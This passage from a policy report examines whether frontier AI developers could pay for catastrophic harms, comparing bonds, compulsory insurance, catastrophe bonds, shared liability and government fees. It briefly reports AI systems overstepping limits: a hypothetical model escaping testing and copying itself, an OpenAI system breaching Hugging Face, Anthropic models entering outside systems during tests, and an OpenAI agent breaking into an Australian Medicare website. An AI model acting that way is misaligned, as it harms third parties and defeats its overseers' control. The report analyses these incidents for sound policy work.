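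A large disaster would bankrupt some developers, but the courts would still work and the victims could be identified. Trout gives the example of a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The damage might range from billions to a few hundred billion dollars.

Other harms would be too great for anyone to pay for. Trout cites a scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's, not specific to AI, in which a major cyberattack exposes the world economy to $3.5 trillion in losses, while US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion. Human extinction would leave nobody to sue. Lawsuits over smaller harms can also fail if many AI systems interact and victims cannot prove whose model caused the damage.

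### Three kinds of developer

The publicly traded technology groups are the richest developers. Trout reports that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were all highly profitable in mid-2025, and that each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Frontier laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI have fast-growing revenue but thin or negative profits. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating loss was $567 million, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Its net loss was much larger, at $23.29 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that most of the net loss for the first nine months of the year came from revaluing convertible notes and similar liabilities, which uses up no cash. The notes can turn into shares, so they become a larger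 liability on paper as the company becomes more valuable.

Anthropic has a great deal of cash. Anthropic (2026) announced that its stock market listing in November, together with a private sale of shares, raised $119.5 billion, of which existing shareholders received about $2 billion. The listing left the company with about $230 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). The underwriters bought extra shares for another $12 billion, bringing the total to roughly $240 billion before fees.

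It has also promised to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. About $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030, nearly twice its present cash. OpenAI publishes less, but it told investors in October that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

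Small developers have much less. By Trout's figures, in mid-2025 the Canadian company Cohere had annual revenue of about $100 million and the French company Mistral about $30 million. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, may earn nothing from most of the copies and cannot recall them. If the developer is based abroad, a victim who wins in a US court may need a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

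| Developer | Claim of $1.5 billion | Disaster of $200 billion | Harm of $3.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large listed group | Pays easily | Might pay by borrowing and selling assets | Cannot pay |
| Anthropic | Pays from about eight days' revenue | Could pay from its cash today, but perhaps not years later | Its cash would cover about 7% |
| Developer with $100 million a year in revenue | Owes 15 years' revenue | Cannot pay | Cannot pay |

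The middle cell of the table depends on timing. Lawsuits over a disaster in 2028 might not end until 2031, and by then Anthropic will have had to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing. It might be able to pay damages now but not later, like a firm whose owners take the money out before judgment, although Anthropic would have spent the money on its business. A large deposit would keep some of that money available for damages.

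### Why market value is not money for victims

Anthropic's market value was about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, more than five times its cash. Victims cannot collect that sum. It is what investors would pay for the company's shares, mostly because they expect future profits. Shareholders own those shares and do not have to pay the company's debts.

The company could sell new shares to pay a judgment, but only to investors who knew about the disaster. Suppose victims had claims of $500 billion, and customers left, reducing the value of the business apart from its cash to $100 billion. With $240 billion in cash, the company would have $340 billion in all. New investors would refuse to buy shares, because the first $160 billion they put in would go to the victims. The victims would recover at most 68% of their losses, even though the company had been worth $1.3 trillion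 before the disaster.

A developer's value can also fall without an accident. Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October 2026 and at $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion a month later, The Paypers reports. The seven founders' own wealth would not help much either. They hold about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the listing price. A personal guarantee from the owner can make a small firm's bond effective, but these founders would be pledging shares that a disaster would make nearly worthless.

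Victims also have to share what is left. When a US company liquidates, lenders with collateral collect from it first. The costs of the bankruptcy and certain wages and taxes come next. Accident victims follow, along with other ordinary creditors such as suppliers and unsecured bondholders, and all of them receive the same fraction of what they are owed. Fines and punitive damages usually come later, and shareholders come last.

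Large spending commitments can reduce what victims receive if a developer goes bankrupt. Anthropic's commitments include about $161 billion to Broadcom, $121 billion to Google, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI unit and $110 billion to Amazon, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). If a bankrupt developer broke such contracts, the suppliers could claim damages, minus what they earned by reselling the capacity. Suppose that $100 billion remained for ordinary creditors, and that the developer owed victims $50 billion and suppliers $150 billion. Each creditor would get 50 cents on the dollar, so the victims would receive $25 billion instead of the full $50 billion they would have received without the suppliers' claims. A deposit that the government already held for victims would mostly not be shared with other creditors.

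### Trout's $20 billion test

Trout asked in 2025 whether leading AI developers would be judgment-proof if they suddenly owed $20 billion. He chose that sum because he thinks it is about the most commercial insurers could cover for one company. The largest liability policies are in the low billions, and a few companies hold several of them.

He found it very implausible that the big listed groups would fail the test. He thought it would plausibly bankrupt many of the start-ups, whose main assets were software, which sells for little in a bankruptcy, and staff, who can leave. Anthropic was a possible exception because it might be able to raise more money. He was unsure about OpenAI, whose investors might either rescue it or rush to sell. He considered Elon Musk's xAI safer because of Musk's fortune and the company's supercomputer.

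His figures are now out of date for the largest laboratories. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion when he wrote, and a $20 billion debt would now take about a twelfth of its cash. OpenAI raised $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). The test's result is still the same for a developer of Cohere's size.

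But the $20 billion is what insurers can supply, and an AI disaster could cost much more. If the debt were $500 billion, Anthropic would fail the test too, despite its cash. So Trout's result shows that compulsory commercial insurance would add little to what the richest developers could already pay, but not that they could pay for the worst disasters.

Trout concludes, to his surprise, that a shortage of assets is not the main reason developers take too little care. He thinks Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash.

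### Whether developers already have enough to lose

A company's market value cannot compensate victims, but it can still deter misconduct, because shareholders lose it if a disaster destroys the company. Anthropic's shareholders have about $1.3 trillion at stake. A $20 billion bond would add only about 1.5% to that, so a company that cares about its shareholders would seem to have enough reason to be careful without one.

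Suppose a safety delay would cost shareholders $30 billion in lost business and lower the chance of a disaster that destroys their $1.3 trillion company from 2% to 1%. The delay would save them an average of $13 billion, so they would reject it. If the disaster would cost other people $3.5 trillion, the delay would save those people an average of $35 billion. This is the ordinary judgment-proof problem on a scale of trillions of dollars. The shareholders' stake makes the company careful, but less careful than it should be.

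The fear of bankruptcy can also work against safety. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the owners of a failed firm lose its future profits as well as its assets. If an accident is the most likely cause of failure, the firm may take more care than it should. If poor profits are the more likely cause, it takes even less care than a model based only on its assets predicts. Trout puts many AI start-ups in the second group, because falling behind rivals is a more immediate threat to them than a rare disaster.

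Anthropic's finances partly fit this description. The company warns in its prospectus that its computing costs are mostly fixed while its revenue depends on usage, so slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. For now, its cash would cover more than three times its commitments for the next 12 months, so it is under less pressure than most of the companies Trout had in mind.

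Reputation gives developers another reason for care, especially in preventing frequent mistakes that customers notice. A company that stops its chatbot from inventing facts wins business, but it gets little credit for preventing a disaster nobody has yet seen. Developers also share the damage from a disaster. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that a serious incident at another company could cause a public backlash against the whole industry. If four companies share the losses equally, the careless one bears only a quarter of the loss it caused.

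US nuclear operators faced the same problem and set up a joint body, backed by federal regulators, to inspect one another's plants. But they did so only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

Investors could demand more care from developers, but they may also expect a government rescue. Trout thinks governments increasingly regard AI as vital to the economy and national security, and a company that expects the state to save it has less to fear. But he adds that a disaster might bring harsh regulation, which would make a rescue less likely. As evidence that developers neglect the worst risks, he cites press reports of hurried safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey records opinions about the field, so it doesn't show how much of the neglect comes from limited liability.

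### Insurance at the end of 2026

Insurers are withdrawing cover for AI risks from their standard policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has published several exclusions for generative AI. The National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* reports that one removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions in 49 states for general liability policies alone. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and AIG has said that it has no current plans to use its own. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could be enough to remove cover.

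These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. Developers have a further problem because one faulty model can hurt many insured clients at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 0.1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, it pays about $10 million in a typical year. If all the clients rely on one model that fails once in a thousand years, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year the model fails. An insurer with $1 billion in capital can survive the independent losses but not the model failure.

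Specialist insurers sell cover for AI in small amounts. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the paper that the largest developers want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that nobody sells it. Some policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the client cannot explain, which could rule out most advanced models.

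Even a small policy can have some value, because insurers often test a model before they cover it.

OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. It was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Both companies have reportedly explored a captive, an insurer owned by its only client. If a developer puts $1 billion into a captive, victims may be able to claim money that the developer would otherwise have spent. But the loss still falls on the developer, and no outsider has a reason to check its conduct unless the captive buys cover from other insurers.

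According to *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* in The National Law Review, Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### A bond that every large developer can post

Bonds pushed small operators out of the oil fields, while large operators could usually pay for the damage they caused. The largest AI developers can all post a bond, but none can pay for the worst harm. Suppose a government required a $1 billion cash bond. Anthropic has about 240 times that much. If the money could earn eight percentage points more elsewhere, the bond would cost the company $80 million a year, less than half a day's revenue. No large developer would leave because of it, and the bond would cover only 0.03% of a $3.5 trillion loss.

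Requiring a bond large enough to cover that loss would amount to a ban, because no developer could post it, not even Alphabet or Microsoft. An intermediate sum, such as $100 billion, could do some good by guaranteeing money for the victims of a large disaster, but a deposit of that size would tie up about two-fifths of Anthropic's cash while its computing bills were coming due.

The $1 billion bond would still sort smaller developers by capital. A developer with $100 million in revenue could not fund it from its own money, and a $50 million specialist insurance policy would cover only a twentieth of it. The bond would shut out that developer whether its model was dangerous or harmless, while the companies with the most powerful models would carry on as before.

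## Proposals for bonds and compulsory insurance on AI developers

No developer could post a bond as large as the worst harm its models might cause, so recent proposals would draw on money from insurers, investors, rival developers or the government. Whoever stands to pay would have a reason to monitor the developer. Several proposals borrow from the way the United States insures nuclear power plants.

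### The nuclear model

Electric utilities were largely unwilling to build nuclear plants until they could buy affordable insurance against a meltdown. As Trout recounts, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 settled who was liable for an accident, required plants to carry insurance, and promised government money for losses above the insured sum. Insurers pooled their capital to sell this insurance through an organization called American Nuclear Insurers. The law now also requires the operators of all licensed reactors to contribute after an accident at any one of them.

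Suppose a reactor accident costs $3 billion and the plant's policy pays $500 million. If the operators of 100 reactors split the other $2.5 billion equally by reactor, they owe $25 million for each one, including those that have never had a fault. They pay none of this until an accident happens.

American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and charges higher premiums to plants it rates as riskier. It also seems to have estimated the overall risk of accidents well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

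The government charged for its own promise much more crudely. It multiplied each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could not lower the fee by running the plant more carefully (Trout 2024, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*).

### Insurers in place of auditors

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to private auditors. Weil opposes a plan in which the government licenses private organizations to check developers' safety, and each developer chooses and pays its own checker. In the version proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), developers that opt in also gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Ball is a fellow of Fathom, the nonprofit that has turned the idea into model legislation.

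Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that a checker who depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer, by contrast, has to pay the claims if it approves a dangerous developer. He points to Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because badly wired buildings were costing them money, and to car insurers that fund crash-prevention ratings.

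Under Weil's plan, the developer would pay an annual premium and the insurer would pay victims up to a minimum sum set by the government. He does not name the sum. The government would also check that insurers are solvent, but it would not have to judge which models are safe. A policy would cover everything the developer does. A new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights would trigger a fresh assessment.

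Weil accepts that for extreme catastrophes an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, because the insurer could not pay the damages either. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

He would also have courts award punitive damages after near misses, set high enough to reflect the catastrophe that almost happened. Suppose a careless practice leads to a near miss once in 10 years and a $1 trillion catastrophe once in 1,000 years. There are then 100 near misses per catastrophe, so a court would add $10 billion to the damages for each near miss. The developer's expected cost is $1 billion a year, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe. Anthropic could pay $10 billion from its cash, but a developer with $100 million in revenue could not and would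 be judgment-proof for near misses as well.

Trout (2024) criticizes this idea on other grounds. Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Judges and juries would have to guess how close each incident came to catastrophe, and their guesses would vary widely. A developer might then find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to improve safety.

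If insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones, compulsory insurance deters carelessness and sorts developers by risk. Weil accepts that some developers won't be able to afford the premium for their current practices and thinks the system should work that way. That is right only if the premium reflects the danger. He also expects insurers to charge more where a risk is unclear, so a new developer with a harmless model and no record might pay as much as a reckless one. If the new developer were excluded because it couldn't afford that premium, the requirement would be sorting by capital.

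### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, also favors compulsory insurance but thinks most versions would achieve little. He describes a bad version in which many developers, and many businesses that use their models, must each carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. In that version, insurers may exclude whatever they like, and any insurer may provide the cover.

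Several large insurers would probably sell such policies. But Trout expects them to compete for customers, put little effort into assessing the risk, and wait to see what claims arrive. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. The largest developers would meet the requirement through their own captive insurers, so no outsider would check on them.

His alternative applies only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and its insurer could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure or harm from biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The insurer would need a strong credit rating and could not be a captive.

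Trout expects no ordinary insurer to sell such a policy. Based on conversations with insurers, he thinks a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6% to 10% of the limit a year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He would therefore have the government press developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its clients, as nuclear operators did. If the developers refused, the government would force insurance companies into a pool like American Nuclear Insurers, which would charge more than a mutual.

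A mutual insurer would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers to inspect other members. If five developers shared its losses equally, a $2 billion claim would cost each $400 million, so each would have a reason to care how the other four behaved.

The $2 billion is small compared with the cash of the richest developers, and the policy creates moral hazard for harms below the limit. So the mandate would deter a rich developer only if the insurer inspected it and made cover depend on the results.

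Trout also warns that a single insurer for the whole industry could hold standards down. When courts decide whether a developer was negligent, in practice they compare its conduct with the rest of the industry's. An insurer that covers every developer can then reduce claims by keeping the industry's usual standards low. He therefore wants **strict liability**, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

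### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond is an investment whose buyers lose their money if a defined disaster happens, whereas the other bonds in these debates are guarantees posted with an authority. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Reti and Weil's essay *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes them for AI.

The developer sets up a separate legal entity to issue the bond. Investors buy it, and the entity holds their money in safe assets. Every year the developer pays the investors a fee, called the coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If the defined disaster occurs, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors eventually get their money back.

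Reti and Weil assume that a disaster would cost investors an average of 2% of their money a year. Investors in poorly understood risks want several times that as compensation, so the essay estimates the coupon as

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year.

If five large developers each paid about $10 million, the $50 million total would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. The essay suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

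The bond's payment trigger has to be clear enough for investors to price. A court judgment is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as a model gaining access to resources above a set amount without human help, would release money faster but might not match the disasters the bond is meant to cover. Payment could also begin once AI-related losses across the whole industry pass a threshold. That avoids arguments over whose model was at fault, but a careless developer shares the consequences with careful ones. Reti and Weil suggest combining methods, such as moving money into escrow after a technical failure and paying it out once a court confirms liability.

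The incentive for safety would be a lower coupon for developers that score better on an independent index of safety practices. At the proposed size, this incentive is very weak. A developer that cut the coupon on a $100 million bond from 14% to 10% would save $4 million a year, about half an hour of Anthropic's revenue. Even with a $1 billion bond, it would save $40 million, about five hours' revenue. If the disaster happens, investors lose their money and the developer does not have to repay them, whereas it would have to repay a surety company.

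The essay also argues that if nobody bought the bonds, it would suggest the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. Investors might also refuse because they couldn't estimate the risk, or because an AI disaster would lower the value of their technology shares at the same time. They could protect themselves by betting against those shares, but they would then have less reason to study how safe the developer is.

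### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that the other frontier developers pay the liabilities a bankrupt one cannot. Like the reactor owners, they would pay only after a disaster. He models this on US state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer.

Suppose a disaster costs $100 billion and the developer responsible can pay $20 billion. If three rivals must cover 50%, 30% and 20% of the remainder, they owe $40 billion, $24 billion and $16 billion. Lowering the yearly chance of that disaster from 1% to 0.5% would save the first rival an average of $200 million a year. Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing on common practices and forming mutuals. He suggests exempting such agreements from antitrust law.

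He would set each firm's share by its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Because these measure only scale, a careful developer with large models would owe more than a careless one with smaller models, which is also the weakness of the government's nuclear fee. Even if the shares were wrong, developers would still have a reason to press their rivals to be safer, since any developer that owes a share benefits when the others become safer.

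Friedman addresses moral hazard by making the rivals pay only after the responsible developer has exhausted its own assets. He concedes that bankrupting a developer close to a safety breakthrough might do more harm than good, and suggests that the rivals' money could be a loan in that case.

The rule would not directly keep out small developers, because nobody has to raise money in advance. But large developers would have to pay for a small one's disasters, so they would want to exclude it, as much for its lack of money as for any carelessness. The rule also fails if a disaster bankrupts the rivals too or costs more than the whole industry owns. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. He wrote the essay as a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, after a summer fellowship at the Institute for Law & AI, where Weil is also a fellow.

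### A fee paid to the government

Under Trout's 2024 proposal, the government would take on AI developers' liability for disasters that no private insurer can cover. In return, anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to pay a fee for each training run. If experts put the chance that a run leads to a $1 trillion disaster at 0.01%, the fee would be $100 million.

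The probabilities would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To discourage lying, the government would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Answers that are more common than the group predicted earn a bonus. For example, if 30% of experts say the risk is above 1%, and the group had predicted that only 20% would say so, that answer earns the bonus. People tend to think that others share their opinion, so those who hold a view expect it to be more common than other people do. Their honest answer is therefore the one most likely to be more common than the group predicted.

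Developers would still gain from understating the risk, so Trout proposes ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, making sure that most respondents are independent, and fining anyone who colludes.

The fees would pay for safety research, and the government would match developers' contributions by a formula that favors projects with many contributors. A project's total funding would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing.

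Unlike the other compulsory payments, the fee is collected before any disaster. After human extinction there would be no court to order payment and no victim to receive it, but the developer would already have paid. Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof for such a disaster, so the fee can deter it but can't compensate anyone.

The fee would mostly affect how large a model a developer trains. Two developers training models of the same size would pay the same regardless of how careful they were, unless the survey asked about them individually. A developer could lower its fee by funding research that made experts less worried, but its competitors' fees would fall too. Trout acknowledges that both the survey method and the matching formula need more testing.

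### The same disaster under each plan

The table applies the plans to a developer that owns $3 billion and causes $10 billion of harm. It assumes that the developer's catastrophe bond has raised $100 million and that the government program covers a disaster of this size.

| Plan | Developer pays | Others pay | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $3 billion | Nothing | $7 billion |
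| Compulsory insurance of $2 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion (insurer) | $5 billion |
| Catastrophe bond | $3 billion | $0.1 billion (investors) | $6.9 billion |
| Shared liability | $3 billion | $7 billion (rivals) | Nothing |
| Government insurance | Only its earlier fee | $10 billion (government) | Nothing |

In the first four rows, the developer loses everything it owns, just as it would under ordinary liability. Any extra deterrence therefore has to come before the disaster, either from a premium that falls when the developer takes more care or from insurers or rivals who insist on changes. In the last row, the developer keeps its $3 billion, so the fee has to replace the deterrent effect of liability as well as add to it.

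### Objections

One objection is that insurers cannot price the risk, because AI has almost no history of large losses and models change within months. Weil replies that an insurer doesn't need to know the exact probability of a loss, only a price at which it is willing to offer cover. Insurers covered satellite launches before any insured launch had failed, and nuclear plants before any had melted down.

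Trout's review of past catastrophes supports part of this reply. He finds that insurers price a danger fairly well once they have recognized it. Cyber insurers kept their losses to 32.4% of premiums in 2017, although the NotPetya attack cost insurers $3 billion. But insurers fail badly with dangers nobody has considered. Before the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, they often covered terrorism at no extra charge. Afterwards the price of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

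Insurers can also keep total losses below total premiums more easily than they can tell which clients are more dangerous, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that they can tell this for AI developers. Trout replies that even a crude premium, based on a developer's size and the uses of its models, would make developers bear some of the cost of expanding so fast. That would reduce harm by slowing their expansion, but it would not reward them for taking care.

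**Insurers will not monitor.** An insurer that pays to find a better safety practice may see a competitor copy it and offer the same client a lower price. Cyber insurers, for example, mostly relied on questionnaires. Trout proposes having only one insurer, and cites studies in which monopoly insurers invested more in preventing losses.

A low limit on cover is a further problem. If a disaster would cost $200 billion and the policy pays $2 billion, the insurer gains only 1% of the benefit of preventing it. Weil and Trout both think this matters less than it seems. Weil argues that stronger security, better containment and closer monitoring prevent both the small accidents that insurers pay for and the large ones that they don't. He gives the example of a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI system breached the AI company Hugging Face after safeguards and containment had failed. This overlap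 is plausible for models that escape control but weaker for a model that helps someone design a biological weapon, because the safeguards against that do little to prevent the everyday losses that lead to claims.

Requiring $1 billion of cover from every developer would shut out small ones. If insurers charged 10% of the limit, that cover would cost $100 million a year, which is about half a day's revenue for Anthropic and a whole year's revenue for a developer of Cohere's size. Trout's proposal avoids this by applying only to the largest developers, and he says smaller ones could carry less cover if the rule were extended to them. He argues that banning captives also protects competition, because if the largest developers insured themselves, nobody would build a market for the rest.

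Limiting the rule to the largest developers keeps almost nobody out of the market, but it leaves small, reckless developers without cover. This is reasonable only while dangerous models are too expensive for small firms to train.

**Insurance crowds out direct regulation.** Governments that rely on insurers may never develop the expertise to regulate AI themselves. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, goes further and argues that only licensing and testing before release will work, because bonds and insurance rely on money to make up for harm afterwards, and money cannot make up for a catastrophe.

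Neither Weil nor Trout offers insurance as a complete answer, so this argument is weaker against their proposals. Weil wants public oversight of the extreme risks. Trout replies that private and public rules can strengthen each other, as when insurers lobbied for a law requiring airbags. He also answers the worry that insurers would lobby to weaken liability, citing a study of changes to US accident law in the 1970s and 1980s that found little sign that insurers had influenced them.

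### What the law requires

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The main House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would not require AI developers to buy insurance, post a bond or hold a minimum amount of assets.

The bill follows the auditor model that Weil criticizes. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. The Commerce Department could revoke the license of a verifier that approved unsafe models. But a bad assessment would expose a licensed verifier to almost no liability, because victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious injury, and only if they proved willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

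Weil thinks Congress could add insurance to the bill with a single amendment. That amendment would also have to change the bill's immunity clause, which protects a licensed verifier from "all claims for loss" from a catastrophic risk in a model it assessed. An insurer that became a verifier could argue that the clause protected it from the claims it had promised to pay.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning incident reporting, outside auditing or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. It does not list insurance, so a state could probably still require it. However, a state rule that made insurers inspect models might count as outside auditing, and without inspections the insurance would do little to deter carelessness.

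Other federal drafts take a similar approach. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a draft that would require testing, published safety plans and outside evaluators, but mentions no compulsory insurance. CNA reports that developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that senators were discussing a duty to take reasonable precautions, with government auditors testing products.

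State bills have mostly converged on making developers publish safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Even audit requirements have been hard to pass. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits from 2028, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Its successor, SB 53, originally included a requirement for independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped it to answer opponents. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

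Illinois has considered a bill that would instead protect developers from liability for mass-casualty harm if they met its conditions on safety protocols and transparency reports. A state senator filed the bill, SB 3444, in February 2026, and OpenAI supported it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Such a shield would also undermine compulsory insurance, because an insurer pays only what its client owes. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, similarly warned California's advisers on AI policy that insurance probably won't work without liability.

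The European Parliament came closest to compulsory cover in October 2020, when it asked for a law requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance. The European Commission left that requirement out of the AI liability directive it proposed in 2022 and abandoned in 2025. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the independent bodies that certify high-risk systems to carry insurance, but does not require it of developers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services do not require developers to carry insurance either, and the UK had no general AI statute at the end of 2025.

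The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would impose strict liability without compulsory insurance. A frontier developer would be liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, badly disrupted critical infrastructure or destroyed more than $1 billion of property. A developer that released a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. All frontier developers that helped build the model would be liable together, so victims could collect from a solvent one if another went bankrupt. Unlike Friedman's rule, the bill would not hold rivals liable if they had no part in the model.

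The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), warns that such a failure could be too large for any insurer to cover. Yet the bill does not require developers to set aside money. If a developer that had built its model alone went bankrupt, victims could win their case and still collect only a fraction of their losses.

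## How a bond on an AI developer would run from posting to forfeiture

This example uses a hypothetical $500 million conduct bond. Under a conduct bond, the developer loses money for breaking rules, whether or not anyone is hurt. The bond is not meant to pay the victims of a disaster.

| Question | Rule in the example |
|---|---|
| Who posts it? | Any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power |
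| When? | Before it starts testing its first such model |
| In what form? | Cash, a letter of credit, or a surety bond that the surety company must pay on demand |
| Who decides on a breach? | A three-person panel, separate from the regulator's inspectors |
| How fast? | Within 30 days for a missed deadline, and 90 days for anything that needs an investigation |
| When does the developer get it back? | Two years after it shuts down its last covered model, or five years after it releases a model's weights |

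### Which developers, and when

Computing power is a better guide than revenue to which developers should post a bond, because models trained with more of it are generally more capable and so potentially more hazardous. Revenue appears in audited accounts, but the House bill's $5 billion revenue threshold would exempt a start-up with a dangerous model. The regulator would have to check each developer's reported computing power against its cloud bills and chip purchases. It should also count computing power across the whole corporate group, or a laboratory could avoid the bond by training each model in a separate subsidiary.

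The bond has to start before a model's release because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing. According to the consultancy Sibenco, Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during tests, after someone gave them internet access by mistake. A bond due at release would not have covered a new developer that made the same mistake before its first release.

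### What counts as a breach

| Breach | Forfeiture | What the regulator must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a required safety test | $100 million | The date of the test |
| Reporting an incident more than three days after discovering it | $2 million for each extra day | When staff recorded the incident and when they reported it |
| Breaking the developer's published safety plan | Up to $50 million | What the plan promised and what the developer did |
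| Harming outsiders after failing to take reasonable precautions | Up to $250 million | The cause of the harm and the missing precaution |
| Hiding an incident or falsifying records | The whole $500 million | That staff knew about it |

The regulator can prove a missed test or a late report from dates alone. A breach of a safety plan is harder to use as grounds for forfeiture, because the developer writes the plan and can avoid breaching it by promising very little. The regulator would therefore have to set minimum requirements for these plans.

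The rule on harm resembles a criminal offense that Australia is considering. The offense would apply to a company whose AI model causes harm if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm," according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

### Testing the rules on the Australian Medicare breach

The incident behind that proposal is a good test of the bond. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching public medical spending when it broke into a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It read files that were not public, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's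 Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts, released by the Australian government, that show how long each step took.

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the website | |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of agent runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a government inbox meant for security tips from the public | 29 |
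| September 11 | Government staff see the email | 1 |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the website | 4 |

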